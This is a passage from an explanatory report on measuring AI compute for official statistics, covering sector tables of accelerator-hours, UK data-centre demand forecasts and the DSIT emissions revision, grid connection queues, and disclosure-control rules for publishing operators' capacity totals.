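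The matching would be wrong in some predictable cases. A multinational may pay for all its cloud services through one subsidiary, perhaps in another country. Resellers would appear as large users. A company such as Google also uses its own machines for its own products without billing anyone.

The largest error would come from the chain of suppliers, since the hospital's compute would be counted under the model provider. The model provider could apply the same method and match its own customers to industry codes, which would assign the compute to the software firm. If the software firm did the same, the compute would be assigned to the hospital. A statistical office could practically ask every large model provider, because there are only a few, but it would have to sample the far more numerous software firms.

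At each step, a company needs a rule for splitting shared machines. One possibility is

sector's accelerator-hours = hours spent running the model × sector's share of that model's tokens,

with output tokens given more weight than input tokens, and cached input less, because they take different amounts of chip time. If a model ran for 10 million accelerator-hours and medical software firms accounted for 3% of its weighted tokens, those firms would receive 300,000 hours. The provider could take the weights from its price list, although prices also include profit and may not follow chip time closely.

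### Data centres in the national accounts

National accounts already include supply and use tables, which list the industries that make each product and the industries that spend money on it. In principle, the use table gives a ministry the breakdown it needs, with computing services in one row and industries such as banking, hospitals and film production in the columns.

*Data centres and the UK National Accounts*, published by the ONS in August 2026, explains that the ONS's tables cannot yet show compute use by sector because they record the parts of a data centre separately.

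| Part | How the ONS records it |
|---|---|
| Building, wiring and cooling | Investment in "other buildings and structures" |
| Servers, storage and network equipment | Investment in ICT equipment |
| Back-up generators and standalone racks | Investment in other machinery |
| Software, including AI models | Investment in software, or a running cost if the licence lasts a year or less |
| Cloud and hosting services | Output of the seller and a running cost for business customers |
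| Imported servers | Imports of goods, as well as investment by the owner |
| Imported cloud services | Imports of services, mostly with other telecoms and computer services |

Investment is counted under the industry of the economic owner, meaning whoever bears the risks and receives the benefits of owning the asset. Investment in one data centre can therefore be split among several industries, for example if a property company owns the building and a cloud company owns the servers. The operator counts as the owner under a financial lease, but the leasing company does under an operational lease.

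The ONS also assigns each reporting business to one industry, according to its main activity. Data centres fit best under code 63110, data processing and hosting, but a property company that owns ten of them still reports under real estate. The supply and use tables also don't show code 63110 separately, because they stop at the two-digit level, where hosting is included in a wider group called information services. A revised classification is due to enter the accounts in 2031 at the earliest, but the ONS says it will not help, because each business will still have only one main activity. American surveys have a similar problem. Allen notes that drug companies count as manufacturers, although many people would consider them part of health care.

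The accounts also treat renting and owning differently. Suppose two banks use the same amount of computing. One rents it from a cloud company, so it appears as a running cost in the column for finance. The other has its own data centre, so the accounts record an investment when it buys the servers, followed by spending on electricity and wages, but no purchase of computing. A table of cloud spending would include the first bank's computing but not the second's. To treat them alike, statisticians would have to estimate what the second bank's machines would have cost to rent.

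If the tables had a row for computing, economists could trace it through the supply chain with a standard technique called input–output analysis. Suppose cloud companies sell 60 units of computing to software firms and 5 to hospitals, and software firms sell 10% of their output to hospitals. Hospitals' estimated use is then 5 + 0.1 × 60 = 11 units. This assumes that every pound spent on software buys the same amount of computing, so a payroll program would be assigned as much as an AI transcription service of the same price. Data from model providers would be better, but input–output analysis could provide estimates for the many software firms that nobody surveys.

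For now, the UK's accounts give only broad totals. For example, imports of computers and communication equipment rose by £4.7 billion between 2024 and 2025, but the ONS cannot tell how much of that increase went into data centres. It is developing a separate "thematic account" for AI, which would rearrange existing figures to show AI-related investment, production and use. No country appears to publish compute use by sector yet.

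### What a doubled budget buys

Even a perfect table of spending would be hard to compare between years, because the price of AI falls so fast. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises work by Epoch AI tracking the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. By that measure, a hospital that doubles its spending in a year can buy 2 × 13 = 26 times as much.

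It gets less than 26 times as much physical computing, because much of the saving comes from better models and software, which need less arithmetic for the same answer. For comparison, the price of computing fell by a factor of about 1.51 a year between 1940 and 2001, according to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, a Portuguese article on the Epoch AI study. The recent rate may be different, but this one serves as an example. If spending doubles every year, the three measures diverge very quickly.

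| | Start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | 100 | 200 | 400 |
| Physical computing, at 1.51-fold cheaper a year | 100 | 302 | 912 |
| Output adjusted for quality, at 13-fold cheaper a year | 100 | 2,600 | 67,600 |

The measures can even move in opposite directions. If the hospital transcribes as many consultations as last year, to the same standard, and its supplier passes on the full fall in cost, the hospital's spending on AI drops by 92%. A table of spending would make health care appear to be using less AI, even though doctors were getting the same service as before.

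The 13-fold figure is too uncertain to use directly in official statistics. It applies only if users always switch to the cheapest model that can do the job, which a hospital with an approved product and a three-year contract will not do. It also varies by task, with 7- to 10-fold a year for game puzzles and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. Earlier estimates varied more. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study in which the cost fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.23-fold on another. At those rates, doubling spending over a year would have bought either 49 or about 6.5 times as much.

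If a statistical office applies the same price index to every sector, the index changes each sector's measured growth but not its share of the total. A sector with 10% of spending also has 10% of quality-adjusted output. The shares change only if sectors face different prices, which they may well do. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a new level of performance falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. A software company that always wants the newest abilities and a hospital that is content with older ones would therefore need separate indexes, which nobody has yet built.

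Physical computing is the right measure for electricity planners and for officials deciding how to share out scarce chips. Spending is suited to questions about costs, trade and dependence on suppliers. Economists studying productivity need quality-adjusted output because they want to know what firms got for their money. For now, they would do better to use several price indexes and report the range of results.

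### A workable table

A first sector table should therefore report physical computing, with spending beside it. A suitable unit is the H100-equivalent hour, which is one hour's use of an H100 or of other chips with the same peak speed at 16-bit precision. Rented hours would count even if the chip sat idle, because nobody else could use it. The figures below are invented and are in millions of hours. They are for a country whose accelerators supplied a billion H100-equivalent hours in a year, equal to about 114,000 H100s in constant use.

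| Sector | Rented from cloud companies | On own hardware | Passed on by suppliers | Final use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers, training | 300 | 100 | 0 | 400 |
| Model providers and software firms, other use | 350 | 50 | −360 | 40 |
| Finance and insurance | 40 | 20 | +90 | 150 |
| Health care | 5 | 5 | +30 | 40 |
| Film, broadcasting and publishing | 15 | 10 | +15 | 40 |
| Other businesses and government | 50 | 15 | +105 | 170 |
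| Households | 0 | 0 | +80 | 80 |
| Customers abroad | 40 | 0 | +40 | 80 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 0 | 1,000 |

The third column of figures removes the double counting. Model providers and software firms rent or own 400 million hours, keep 40 million for their own use and pass on the other 360 million. The column subtracts those 360 million hours from their total and adds them to their customers' totals, so it sums to zero. Health care's total rises from 10 million hours to 40 million once it includes the computing used to provide the services that hospitals buy.

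The table covers chips inside the country. Computing that the country's hospitals and banks use abroad should go in a separate column outside the total. The office should record spending as what each sector pays its direct suppliers, and should not add it up across sectors.

Four groups of firms would have to report. Cloud companies would report rented hours by customer, and large owners of accelerators, including banks with their own data centres, would report hours on their own hardware. EIA's proposed electricity survey could help American officials find those owners. Model providers would divide their hours among their customers' industries, and a sample of software firms would divide their sales the same way. The first two groups could start straight away, filling the first two columns. The third column depends on the agreed rule for splitting shared machines, and its early figures would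 be rough.

More detailed rows would be more useful, especially for drug companies and universities, which do a lot of computing that isn't shown separately in the broad sectors. But a row for film studios might consist almost entirely of one large studio's computing, and the office would then have to merge it with another row.

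## Forecasting demand and measuring unmet demand

A table of compute use by sector covers only what customers have already used. Grid planners and ministries also want to know how much compute customers will want in five or ten years, and how much they want today but cannot get. Forecasters estimate future demand by multiplying several assumptions together. To gauge unmet demand, officials can look at grid connection queues, applications to use research computers, and accelerator rental prices.

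### From users to megawatts

A forecast of inference demand can start with the number of users and end with the power their requests need. The figures below are invented, apart from the last three, which assume the 30-billion-parameter model from the token calculation above and H100s running at a quarter of their peak speed.

| Step | Assumption | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 30 million | 30 million users |
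| Tasks per user | 50 a day | 1.5 billion tasks a day |
| Tokens per task | 20,000 | 30 trillion tokens a day |
| FLOP per token | 6 × 10^10 | 2.1 × 10^19 FLOP/s on average |
| Useful speed per chip | 2.5 × 10^14 FLOP/s | 83,000 chips |
| IT power per chip | 1.4 kW | 117 MW |

This is enough for an average hour. If demand in the busiest hour is twice the average and nobody is willing to wait, the country needs 233 MW. Demand for training compute needs a separate forecast because it depends more on developers' plans than on the number of users.

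If each of the six assumptions is off by a factor of 1.25 in the direction that raises the result, the forecast is too high by a factor of 3.8 (1.25^6), at 446 MW instead of 117 MW. If all six errors lower the result, the forecast is 31 MW. Errors usually cancel to some extent. If they are independent and each is typically a factor of about 1.25, the combined error is typically a factor of about 1.7, which still gives a range of 68 to 202 MW.

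Growth rates add more uncertainty. If tokens per task grow by 30% a year, they reach 3.7 times today's level after five years, but at 60% a year they reach 10.5 times. The assumptions also affect each other. Better chips make each token cheaper, which encourages people to give AI longer tasks, so a forecaster who includes the efficiency gain but keeps the number of tokens fixed will predict too little demand.

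### McKinsey's forecast for Britain

The *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), is the British government's plan for public supercomputers and private data centres. When DSIT published the plan in July 2025, its secretary of state, Peter Kyle, said the country would need at least 6 GW of AI-capable data centre capacity by 2030, according to Computer Weekly's *Data dive*. DSIT (2025) set out the evidence in an annex, using forecasts it had commissioned from the consultancy McKinsey.

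McKinsey forecast consumer use much as in the table above, by multiplying people's daily exchanges with language models by the computing each exchange needs. For businesses, it estimated how much each industry would spend on generative AI and converted that spending into power using an operating cost per watt. It estimated power for training the same way, starting from the known costs of developers such as OpenAI. For ordinary computing, it used worldwide shipments of processors. Most of the figures after 2030 are extrapolations.

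Estimating power use from AI spending can give too high a figure, because some of what a business pays for AI isn't spent on data centres. The annex gives a data centre operating cost of £9.50 per watt for London. At that rate, £1 billion of spending implies 105 MW. If a third of the money went on software firms' wages and profits, the true figure would be 70 MW.

In the main scenario, demand grows from 1.8 GW of IT power in 2024 to 9.6 GW in 2035, with a range of 7.4 to 13.6 GW across the three scenarios. All three assume 2.4 GW for ordinary computing, so the range reflects only differences in AI demand and understates the real uncertainty.

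It is unclear how the government arrived at 6 GW. The annex uses the same number, at least 6 GW of AI-ready capacity by 2030, for the expected result of initiatives such as AI Growth Zones, areas where data centres get faster planning decisions and grid connections. That is supply, whereas Kyle was talking about need. McKinsey's medium forecast of demand in 2030 is similar, at 6.3 GW, including 6.1 GW from the private sector, but both figures cover all computing. In McKinsey's model, ordinary computing made up about two-thirds of demand in 2024 and grows by 6% a year. It would reach about 1.7 GW in 2030, leaving about 4.6 GW for AI in the medium scenario and 6.8 GW in the high one. Kyle's figure could therefore be the supply target restated as a need, a total for all computing mislabelled as AI, or a forecast for AI between McKinsey's medium and high cases. By November 2026, *Data centres*,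 a House of Commons Library briefing (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026), described the government's estimate as around 6 GW of data centre capacity, without limiting it to AI. A grid planner who took the 6 GW to mean AI alone would have to add about 1.7 GW for other computing.

DSIT also warned of a shortage of up to 5 GW by 2030. That figure compares the highest demand forecast, 8.5 GW, with a supply of 3.3 GW. McKinsey thought medium demand more likely, which reduces the gap to 3 GW. But the annex also has a medium scenario for supply, and its chart shows 5.3 GW in 2030. With medium demand and medium supply, the gap is only 1 GW.

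Both forecasts start from 1.8 GW in 2024, so the model assumes that Britain had no unmet demand that year. Yet the same annex describes researchers who could not get enough computing time.

It is unclear whether other parts of government were using DSIT's forecast. The emissions projections in the 2035 climate plan made no allowance for the growth of AI, according to *CO2 from UK data centres could be 'hundreds of times' higher* (Gabbatiss, 2026), an analysis for the climate news site Carbon Brief. The energy secretary, Ed Miliband, said that modelling of overall electricity demand captured new data centres. A parliamentary question in May 2026 asked the energy department how many megawatts of data centre capacity it expected the country to add by 2030. Replying for the department in *Data Centres*, Shanks (2026) said that growth in demand was "inherently uncertain" and that the department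 would test a range of trajectories, but he gave no number in the published part of his answer.

### The hundredfold revision

The annex also estimated that British AI computing would cause between 0.025 and 0.142 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions by 2035, less than 0.05% of the national total. Gabbatiss showed in March 2026 that this was implausible. The upper figure assumed 11.2 GW of AI computing, which would use 88 TWh a year at 90% of capacity. To match the estimate, each kilowatt-hour would have to cause less than 2 grams of emissions, while the government's target for the grid in 2030 is 50 grams per kilowatt-hour. If gas supplied just 5% of the electricity, emissions would be about 2 million tonnes a year.

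After Carbon Brief contacted DSIT, the department deleted the emissions assessment and posted a note saying it was updating the model, according to Gabbatiss. Computer Weekly's *DSIT gets sums badly wrong on AI datacentre carbon footprint* (2026) reports that DSIT took down the whole original document. DSIT published a revised annex on 20 April. Its list of the changes, *Compute Evidence Annex* (2026), gives a new range of 34 to 123 million tonnes over ten years, or 0.9 to 3.4% of projected national emissions.

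The old range was for 2035 alone, while the new one is for a decade. Dividing the new figures by ten gives an average of 3.4 to 12.3 million tonnes a year, which is 136 times the old lower figure and 87 times the old upper one. The widely reported increase of about 100 times comes from this comparison.

DSIT attributed the change to new analysis and "routine review", and did not say what had been wrong. A chart in the original annex suggests an explanation. It covers 2025 to 2035, and its vertical axis runs to 160,000, labelled in thousands. If the unit is tonnes, the chart shows totals of up to about 160 million tonnes. Overlooking the word "thousands" would make the emissions 1,000 times too small, and mistaking a total for the whole period for a single year's emissions would make them about ten times too large. Together, the two mistakes would make the figure about 100 times too small.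 The original model would then have estimated 25 to 142 million tonnes over the period, which is close to the revised range.

The revised annex probably still contains an error of this kind. It projects that AI computing in Britain will consume 0.1 to 0.5 trillion cubic metres of water in 2035. The original annex cited a forecast that all the world's AI would withdraw 4.2 to 6.6 billion cubic metres in 2027, so the lower British figure is about 15 times the top of the global range. Under McKinsey's low and high forecasts for AI, and assuming 90% utilisation, the British projection implies roughly 2,500 to 5,700 litres per kilowatt-hour. If DSIT meant litres instead of cubic metres, that would fall to a believable 2.5 to 5.7 litres.

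The new emissions figures still use McKinsey's forecasts of computing demand, which the listed changes did not alter. The revision therefore neither strengthens nor weakens the case for 6 GW.

### How much capacity Britain has now

A forecast also needs a starting point, and estimates of Britain's present capacity vary by almost a factor of two. Computer Weekly put it at 1.59 GW. It searched the official register of buildings' energy certificates for sites that use unusually large amounts of energy per square metre, found about 190 likely data centres, and estimated their capacity from their floor area, using a sample of sites for which it knew both. It warned that the result was probably too low, because newer chips draw more power in the same space.

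Hahn (2025), in *The UK's data centre boom*, an article for the consultancy Oxford Economics, put current IT power capacity at 2.9 GW. Her team used software to collect details of existing and announced data centres from websites, and counted 266 open sites in 2024. If the 2.9 GW refers to roughly those sites, her estimate is higher than Computer Weekly's because her list has 40% more data centres and their average capacity is about 30% greater. Operators' websites may advertise a site's full capacity before all of its equipment is in place, which would raise her estimate.

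Other estimates fall in between. McKinsey's estimate of 1.8 GW covers about 330 data centres, more than either of the other lists, so it must include many small ones. Clark and colleagues give about 2 GW. BeBeez reports that the National Energy System Operator (NESO), the public body that plans and operates Great Britain's electricity system, counted 2.4 GW of connected facilities.

Electricity meter data suggest much lower use. *Data centre electricity consumption in Great Britain, 2020* (Shah, 2026) gives the official figure for 2024 as 4.5 TWh. This is a constant draw of 0.51 GW, or 32% of Computer Weekly's capacity estimate and 18% of Oxford Economics'. The true percentages are somewhat higher, because the meter figures leave out data centres that companies run for their own use. Shah compares the 2023 figure of 4.1 TWh with NESO's estimate of 7.6 TWh for that year, which NESO calculated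 from capacity and an assumed rate of use.

That rate has a large effect on forecasts. NESO told a parliamentary committee that it expected 5.2 GW of data centres to use just over 20 TWh in 2030, which implies they run at about 44% of capacity. Hahn's forecast of 26.2 TWh implies about 33%. At the 90% Gabbatiss assumed, NESO's 5.2 GW would use 41 TWh.

The forecasts of capacity itself differ mainly because they count different things.

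| Figure for 2030 | GW | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| McKinsey, demand | 6.3 (5.1 to 8.5) | Computing that UK users would want |
| McKinsey, supply | 3.3 or 5.3 | Two of its scenarios for data centre construction |
| NESO | 5.2 (3.7 to 6.3) | Data centres connected in Great Britain |
| Computer Weekly | 4.9 | Existing sites and projects with planning consent |
| Oxford Economics | 9.1 | Existing sites and announced projects |

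NESO's central forecast for all data centres is below the 6 GW that Kyle wanted for AI alone. The Oxford Economics figure is the highest because it includes announced projects that may never get planning permission, funding or a grid connection.

### What a connection queue measures

Developers who want to build a large data centre must request a grid connection years ahead, so their requests look like direct evidence of unmet demand. In Great Britain, the queue for demand connections grew from 41 to 125 GW between November 2024 and June 2025, according to Mondaq's *Pay To Stay* (2026). About 315 data centres accounted for 73 GW. Britain's peak electricity demand in 2025 was 45 GW.

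Many of these projects will never be built. A place in the queue is valuable, so a developer has good reason to apply before it has a customer, or to apply at several sites and build at only one. Several developers may also be competing for the same customer, and each of their projects adds its full capacity to the queue. Oxford Economics, working with the market operator in Australia, also found that connection enquiries significantly overstated likely demand.

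In November 2025 NESO asked developers with agreements to connect to the high-voltage transmission network how far their projects had got. NESO's *Demand Call for Input (CFI) High Level Summary* (2026) reports responses covering 50.8 GW of data centres. Developers of projects totalling 21.6 GW said they had financial commitment and evidence of a final investment decision. Only 32% of data centre projects had a customer for their capacity. The other 68% are not necessarily speculative, because many customers will not sign until the developer has a firm connection date. NESO warned that the responses showed developers' intentions, which it had not yet checked.

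To turn a queue into a forecast, a grid operator can estimate how likely each group of projects is to be finished, and how much of its capacity will be in use by a given year:

expected load = requested capacity × chance of completion × share in use by that year, summed over all groups.

NESO has checked a data centre forecast against the queue by making assumptions about how many projects drop out at each stage. For example, if 40% of the 21.6 GW with financial commitment and 10% of the 29.6 GW without it were built, the total would be 11.6 GW. Developers told NESO that a data centre takes seven years on average to reach its full load. If load grows steadily and every site has been open for three years, the load would be three-sevenths of 11.6 GW, or about 5 GW, which is around a tenth of what developers asked for. Completion rates of 60% and 20% would give 8.1 GW, so the forecast depends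 heavily on dropout rates for a type of project that has little history. In 2025 the average British data centre was 12 MW, while 40 of the 173 projects in the transmission queue were between 500 and 1,500 MW.

Regulators can also make speculation more expensive. Ofgem's *Curate*, a July 2026 consultation by Britain's energy regulator, proposed a commitment fee for data centres. Mondaq reports a range of £237,500 to £712,500 per megawatt for projects of 40 MW or more that need transmission capacity. A developer asking for 500 MW would have to put up £119 million to £356 million in security, and would lose it if it abandoned the project or fell behind its milestones. Ofgem also wants developers to show financing, commercial progress and equipment purchases to keep their place in the queue.

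Such a fee would make the queue a better guide to real projects, but figures from before and after the fee would be hard to compare. If the queue fell from 73 to 30 GW, the fall would come mostly from developers leaving because of the fee, so it would be weak evidence that demand for computing had changed. Ofgem could make the figures comparable by republishing the earlier queue with only the projects that later paid. The fee may also drive out smaller developers with good projects but little cash.

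A register of proposed and operating large loads could help planners find duplicate applications before making a forecast. For each project, it would need to record the site, the company that ultimately owns the developer, the megawatts requested for each year and the customer, if there is one. It should also list which other applications the company would drop if this one succeeded. In the United States, the proposed Form EIA-872 would not provide this information, since it is meant to collect a past year's electricity consumption.

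Even without duplicate applications, a grid connection queue measures demand for power at particular places rather than demand for compute. A company that cannot get a connection near London may rent the same computing in Norway. Britain then loses a data centre, but the company's demand for compute is met.

### Applications for research computers

Public research computers give a more direct measure, because scientists apply for computing time and the operator records how much it grants. According to DSIT's 2025 annex, a GPU cluster run by UK Research and Innovation, the main public research funder, was "oversubscribed by 350%" in the previous year. This could mean that scientists requested 3.5 times the available time or, read literally, 4.5 times. If the operator granted all the time it had, applicants received 29% of what they requested under the first reading and 22% under the second.

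Both readings may overstate the need. Researchers who expect a cut have a reason to ask for more than they need, and a team may send the same project to several computing centres. The time is usually free or heavily subsidised, so requests also include work that nobody would do at commercial prices. A more useful record would separate the hours requested, the hours reviewers considered justified and the hours granted. If scientists asked for 1,000 hours, reviewers approved 600 and the operator granted 250, unmet demand would be 350 hours, not 750.

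But applications also miss people who never apply and projects that scientists have already made smaller. DSIT's roadmap acknowledges that some researchers respond to full systems by limiting their ambitions. The annex gives the example of RETFound, a model that detects disease from images of the eye. Its developers trained it on 8 to 16 Nvidia A100 accelerators for a month. They lacked enough computing power to use the full images, so they reduced them from 1,000 × 1,000 pixels to 128 × 128, which removed more than 98% of the pixels. An application for the computing time they used would show no unmet demand. Funders could find such cases by asking applicants what they would do with ten times as much computing time.

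Britain plans to expand its AI Research Resource, a group of public AI computers, from 21 to 420 EFLOPS by 2030. DSIT justified the target partly by McKinsey's forecast that the public sector would need up to 0.2 GW, which the annex treats as equivalent to about 420 EFLOPS. That is 2,100 EFLOPS per gigawatt, about the same as for the existing machines, which the annex's figures show provide 21 EFLOPS with a little under 0.01 GW, so the conversion seems to leave out improvements in chips. If chips in 2030 do three times as much work per watt, 0.2 GW would supply 1,260 EFLOPS, and 420 EFLOPS would need only 0.07 GW. DSIT would have to decide whether the forecast was for computing or power before it could say how much of the demand its plan would meet.

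### Rental prices

Cloud companies rent accelerators by the hour, and rising rental prices can be an early sign of shortage. Prices are available much sooner than annual survey results, and they reflect demand from firms that never apply for public computing time. But prices can also rise because a factory delay has reduced supply, and they can fall while demand is growing if new data centres open quickly enough.

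Statisticians can separate these causes better if they know how many hours customers rented as well as what they paid. They also need an estimate of the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly customers respond to prices. If a fall of 1% in the price raises use by about 1%, the elasticity is 1. The growth in demand at a constant price is then approximately

growth in hours rented × (new price ÷ old price)^elasticity.

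Suppose customers rent 50% more hours while the price of renting an H100 falls from $2.50 to $2.00 an hour. With a price elasticity of 1, demand at a constant price grew by a factor of 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2, or 20%, and the rest of the increase came from the lower price. If the price had instead risen to $3.00, the same 50% rise in hours would mean that demand had grown by 80%. With an elasticity of 2, the fall to $2.00 would mean that demand had shrunk by 4%. Measuring unmet demand from prices therefore requires knowing the elasticity, which probably differs between a student, who may stop renting when the price rises, and a bank, which may hardly notice.

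A price index needs to follow several chips and adjust for their speed, because the H100 becomes cheaper to rent when a better chip appears, even if computing as a whole is scarce. Officials may learn little from advertised hourly rates about the largest customers, which negotiate contracts lasting years or own their hardware. When those customers reserve most of a new data centre in advance, the price for everyone else can rise sharply even though the total supply has grown. A statistical office could ask cloud companies for average prices by chip and length of contract, along with the number of hours rented and the requests they turned away.

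## Protecting firms' figures in published totals

Cloud companies would answer such questions more readily if they trusted that the results would not expose their figures. Even if the completed forms stay secret, a published total can reveal one firm's figure to anyone who knows most of the others. Statisticians use the term "disclosure control" for the rules and methods that prevent this. The *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2025), a guide for European statistical offices, counts it as disclosure whenever someone can learn something new about a person or organisation from released data, whether an exact value or an estimate.

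Data centre operators and AI developers guard several kinds of fact, for different reasons.

| Fact | Who could use it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Rival AI developers | To judge how large a model the firm could train |
| Utilisation | Customers | To demand a discount when many chips are idle |
| Customers | Rival cloud companies | To approach them with a better offer |
| Plans | Landowners, power companies and chip suppliers | To raise prices before the firm has signed contracts |
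| Locations | Thieves, saboteurs and local opponents | To find the site |

A firm's rivals are the hardest to guard against, because each knows its own figure and can subtract it from the published total. This hardly matters when the total covers thousands of firms of similar size, but when it covers only five, the remainder may be mostly the market leader's figure.

### Three rules for an unsafe total

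A table cell might give the total IT power capacity of all data centres in a region. Let *X* be the total, *N* the number of firms, and *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃ and so on the firms' contributions, from largest to smallest. *Magnitude tabular data*, the sdcTools handbook's chapter on such totals, defines three common rules.

| Rule | The cell is unsafe if |
|---|---|
| Minimum count | *N* < *n*, usually with *n* = 3 |
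| Dominance (*n*, *k*) | *x*₁ + … + *x*ₙ > (*k*/100) × *X* |
| p-percent | *X* − *x*₁ − *x*₂ < (*p*/100) × *x*₁ |

The minimum-count rule prevents exact disclosure. If a cell contains only one firm, the total is that firm's figure, and if it contains two, each can subtract its own figure to find the other's. Felix Ritchie notes in *10 is the safest number that there's ever been* (2022) that some offices treat the minimum as a hard limit and others as the starting point for a discussion about what is safe. Neither approach accounts for how unequal the firms' figures are.

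The dominance rule protects firms' figures by limiting the largest firms' share of a total, but it can still let one large firm closely estimate another's figure. In an example from sdcTools, a cell has a total of 100,000, and its two largest firms contribute 50,000 and 49,000. The cell passes a rule that no single firm may contribute more than 90% of the total. Yet the firm with 49,000 can subtract its own figure from the total and conclude that the other contributed at most 51,000, which is 2% above the true figure.

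The p-percent rule directly tests how closely one firm could estimate another's figure from the published total. The second-largest contributor can estimate the largest firm's figure most closely, because it can subtract the most from the total. Its estimate is *X* − *x*₂, where *X* is the total and *x*₂ is its own contribution, and this is too high by the amount the smaller firms contributed. The rule requires that error to be at least *p* percent of the largest firm's figure. sdcTools recommends the p-percent rule over the dominance rule. *CSO Best Practice for Statistical Disclosure Control of Tabular Data*, by Linehan and Dineen, covers all three rules for Ireland's statistical office.

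EIA mainly uses the p-percent rule, according to *Best Practices and Challenges in Performing Disclosure Reviews* (Kinyon, 2024), a talk by one of its statisticians. The value of *p* varies between surveys, and EIA keeps it secret. *Methods for Tabular Data*, a chapter of the US government's guide to disclosure control, shows how a reader who knows *p* could work out a withheld figure. Suppose an agency withholds a total of 100 and arranges the rest of the table so that readers can work out only that the total is between 80 and 120, which is 20% either way. A reader who also knows that *p* is 20 can calculate that the total is 100.

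### Two regions with the same total

In the invented figures below, both regions have 100 MW, and *p* is 15 for the sake of illustration.

| Operator | North, MW | South, MW |
|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 60 |
| B | 35 | 35 |
| C | 12 | 3 |
| D | 5 | 2 |
| E | 3 | – |
| Total | 100 | 100 |
| B's estimate of A (100 − 35) | 65 | 65 |
| Error | 20, or 44% | 5, or 8% |
| Smallest error allowed at *p* = 15 | 6.75 | 9 |
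| Result | Safe | Unsafe |

South has four respondents, so it passes the minimum-count rule, but EIA would have to withhold South's total under the p-percent rule. A could also estimate B's capacity there as 100 − 60 = 40 MW, which is 14% too high.

Firms may also pool their figures, or a consultant may work for several of them. If B and C combined their figures for North, they would estimate A at 53 MW, which is 18% too high, so A's figure would still be safe. Adding D's figure would lower the estimate to 48 MW, which is 7% too high. *Methods for Tabular Data* gives a version of the rule that allows for such coalitions, but an office seldom knows which firms are pooling figures.

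These calculations have to count each firm as one contributor, even if it has several sites. Form EIA-872 would collect answers by facility, so A's 60 MW in South might be reported as three sites of 20 MW. If EIA treated those sites as separate respondents, the two largest contributions would be B's 35 MW and one of A's 20 MW sites. The remaining 45 MW would easily satisfy the rule, even though B could estimate A's capacity as accurately as before. sdcTools therefore advises offices to add up each firm's sites before applying the rule.

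Grouping sites by owner can still expose a tenant. A region's five operators might be similar in size but all rent their buildings to one AI developer. The regional total would then pass the disclosure rule even though it equaled that developer's capacity there. If EIA asked operators to name their largest tenants, it could apply the rule twice, once with sites grouped by owner and once with sites grouped by user.

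### Why withholding one region means withholding two

Suppose a third region, East, has 180 MW, so the national total is 380 MW. If EIA withheld only South's figure, anyone could recover it:

380 − 100 − 180 = 100 MW.

EIA therefore has to withhold another region, say North, even though North is safe. Readers can then work out only that North and South have 200 MW between them. This combined total also has to pass the rule. B could subtract its own 70 MW in the two regions and estimate A's capacity there at 130 MW. The true figure is 105 MW, so the estimate is 24% too high and the combined total is safe.

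Withholding two regions' figures would not be enough if each region had only one operator, because each operator could subtract its own figure and find the other's. In a table with both rows and columns, at least four cells usually have to be withheld, since every row or column with one withheld cell needs a second. Even then, readers may be able to narrow a withheld figure to a small range. In an example from sdcTools, they can work out from the published totals that one of four withheld cells must lie between 3 and 6.

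Software chooses which extra cells to withhold, aiming to lose as little information as possible. sdcTools reports tests on artificial business data in which the better of two programs withheld between 4% and 15% of cells as extras. The software must also take into account what the agency has published elsewhere. EIA uses such software for its annual report on solar panel shipments, which incorporates figures from a monthly report. EIA would need similar checks for data centres, because the revised utility returns on Form EIA-861 could reveal figures withheld from the results of Form EIA-872.

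EIA withholds nothing from some of its energy supply statistics. *Current Federal Statistical Agency Practices*, another chapter of the US guide, explains that these markets have so few large companies that suppression would have seriously reduced the value of the data. EIA first announces the plan and takes public comments, then warns respondents that a knowledgeable reader may be able to estimate their answers. EIA's *Proposed Change to Data Protection* (2012) gave this warning for its coal surveys but kept protection for companies' costs and revenues. EIA probably cannot take this approach with Form EIA-872, because it plans to collect the answers under a CIPSEA confidentiality pledge.

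### A new site in the quarterly change

Two totals that are each safe to publish alone can reveal a firm's figure when a reader compares them. Suppose C opens a data centre in North during the second quarter, while D and E each add 1 MW.

| Operator in North | First quarter, MW | Second quarter, MW | Change, MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 45 | 0 |
| B | 35 | 35 | 0 |
| C | 12 | 40 | 28 |
| D | 5 | 6 | 1 |
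| E | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 100 | 130 | 30 |

Both totals pass the p-percent rule, but anyone who has read in the local paper that C's site has opened can subtract one total from the other and estimate the site's capacity at 30 MW, only 7% too high. An office should therefore test the change between totals as a separate cell. sdcTools suggests a lower *p* for quantities that can be negative, such as changes, because outsiders find the smaller contributions harder to guess.

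Annual figures reduce this risk, since more firms are likely to have expanded within a year than within a quarter. Electricity use also reveals less than capacity does, because a new data centre can take years to reach its full load. Form EIA-872, which would collect electricity use once a year, would therefore be safer than a quarterly count of capacity in megawatts.

### Publishing something about South

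An office that cannot publish South's exact total has several alternatives to leaving a blank.

It can merge South with a neighbouring region, but this works only if the neighbour has other large operators. Suppose West has 60 MW, of which A owns 50 MW, B 5 MW and E 5 MW. In the merged region, B would estimate A's capacity at 120 MW when the true figure is 110 MW, and the cell would still fail. If West's 60 MW instead belonged to two other operators, F with 40 MW and G with 20 MW, B would estimate A's 60 MW at 125 MW.

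A large country may have to merge all its regions into a national total. The industry's concentration does not rule out publishing one. Epoch AI estimated that five American firms owned 71% of the world's AI compute. Even if two of them had held nearly all of that, the other 29% would hide the larger firm's figure well, leaving an error of at least 29/71, or 41%, in an estimate of it. A national total gives less protection in a small country. Portugal's may be little more than the capacity of the Sines site once that site is complete.

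Publishing a range gives users a rough idea of the total. If EIA published the total for South as "75 to 150 MW", B could conclude only that A had at most 115 MW. The office has to fix the bands in advance, because a range centred on the true total would reveal it. Wide bands suit computing better than most industries, since capacity that doubles in a year will still move from one band to the next. But according to sdcTools, there is a perception that most users prefer actual figures to ranges.

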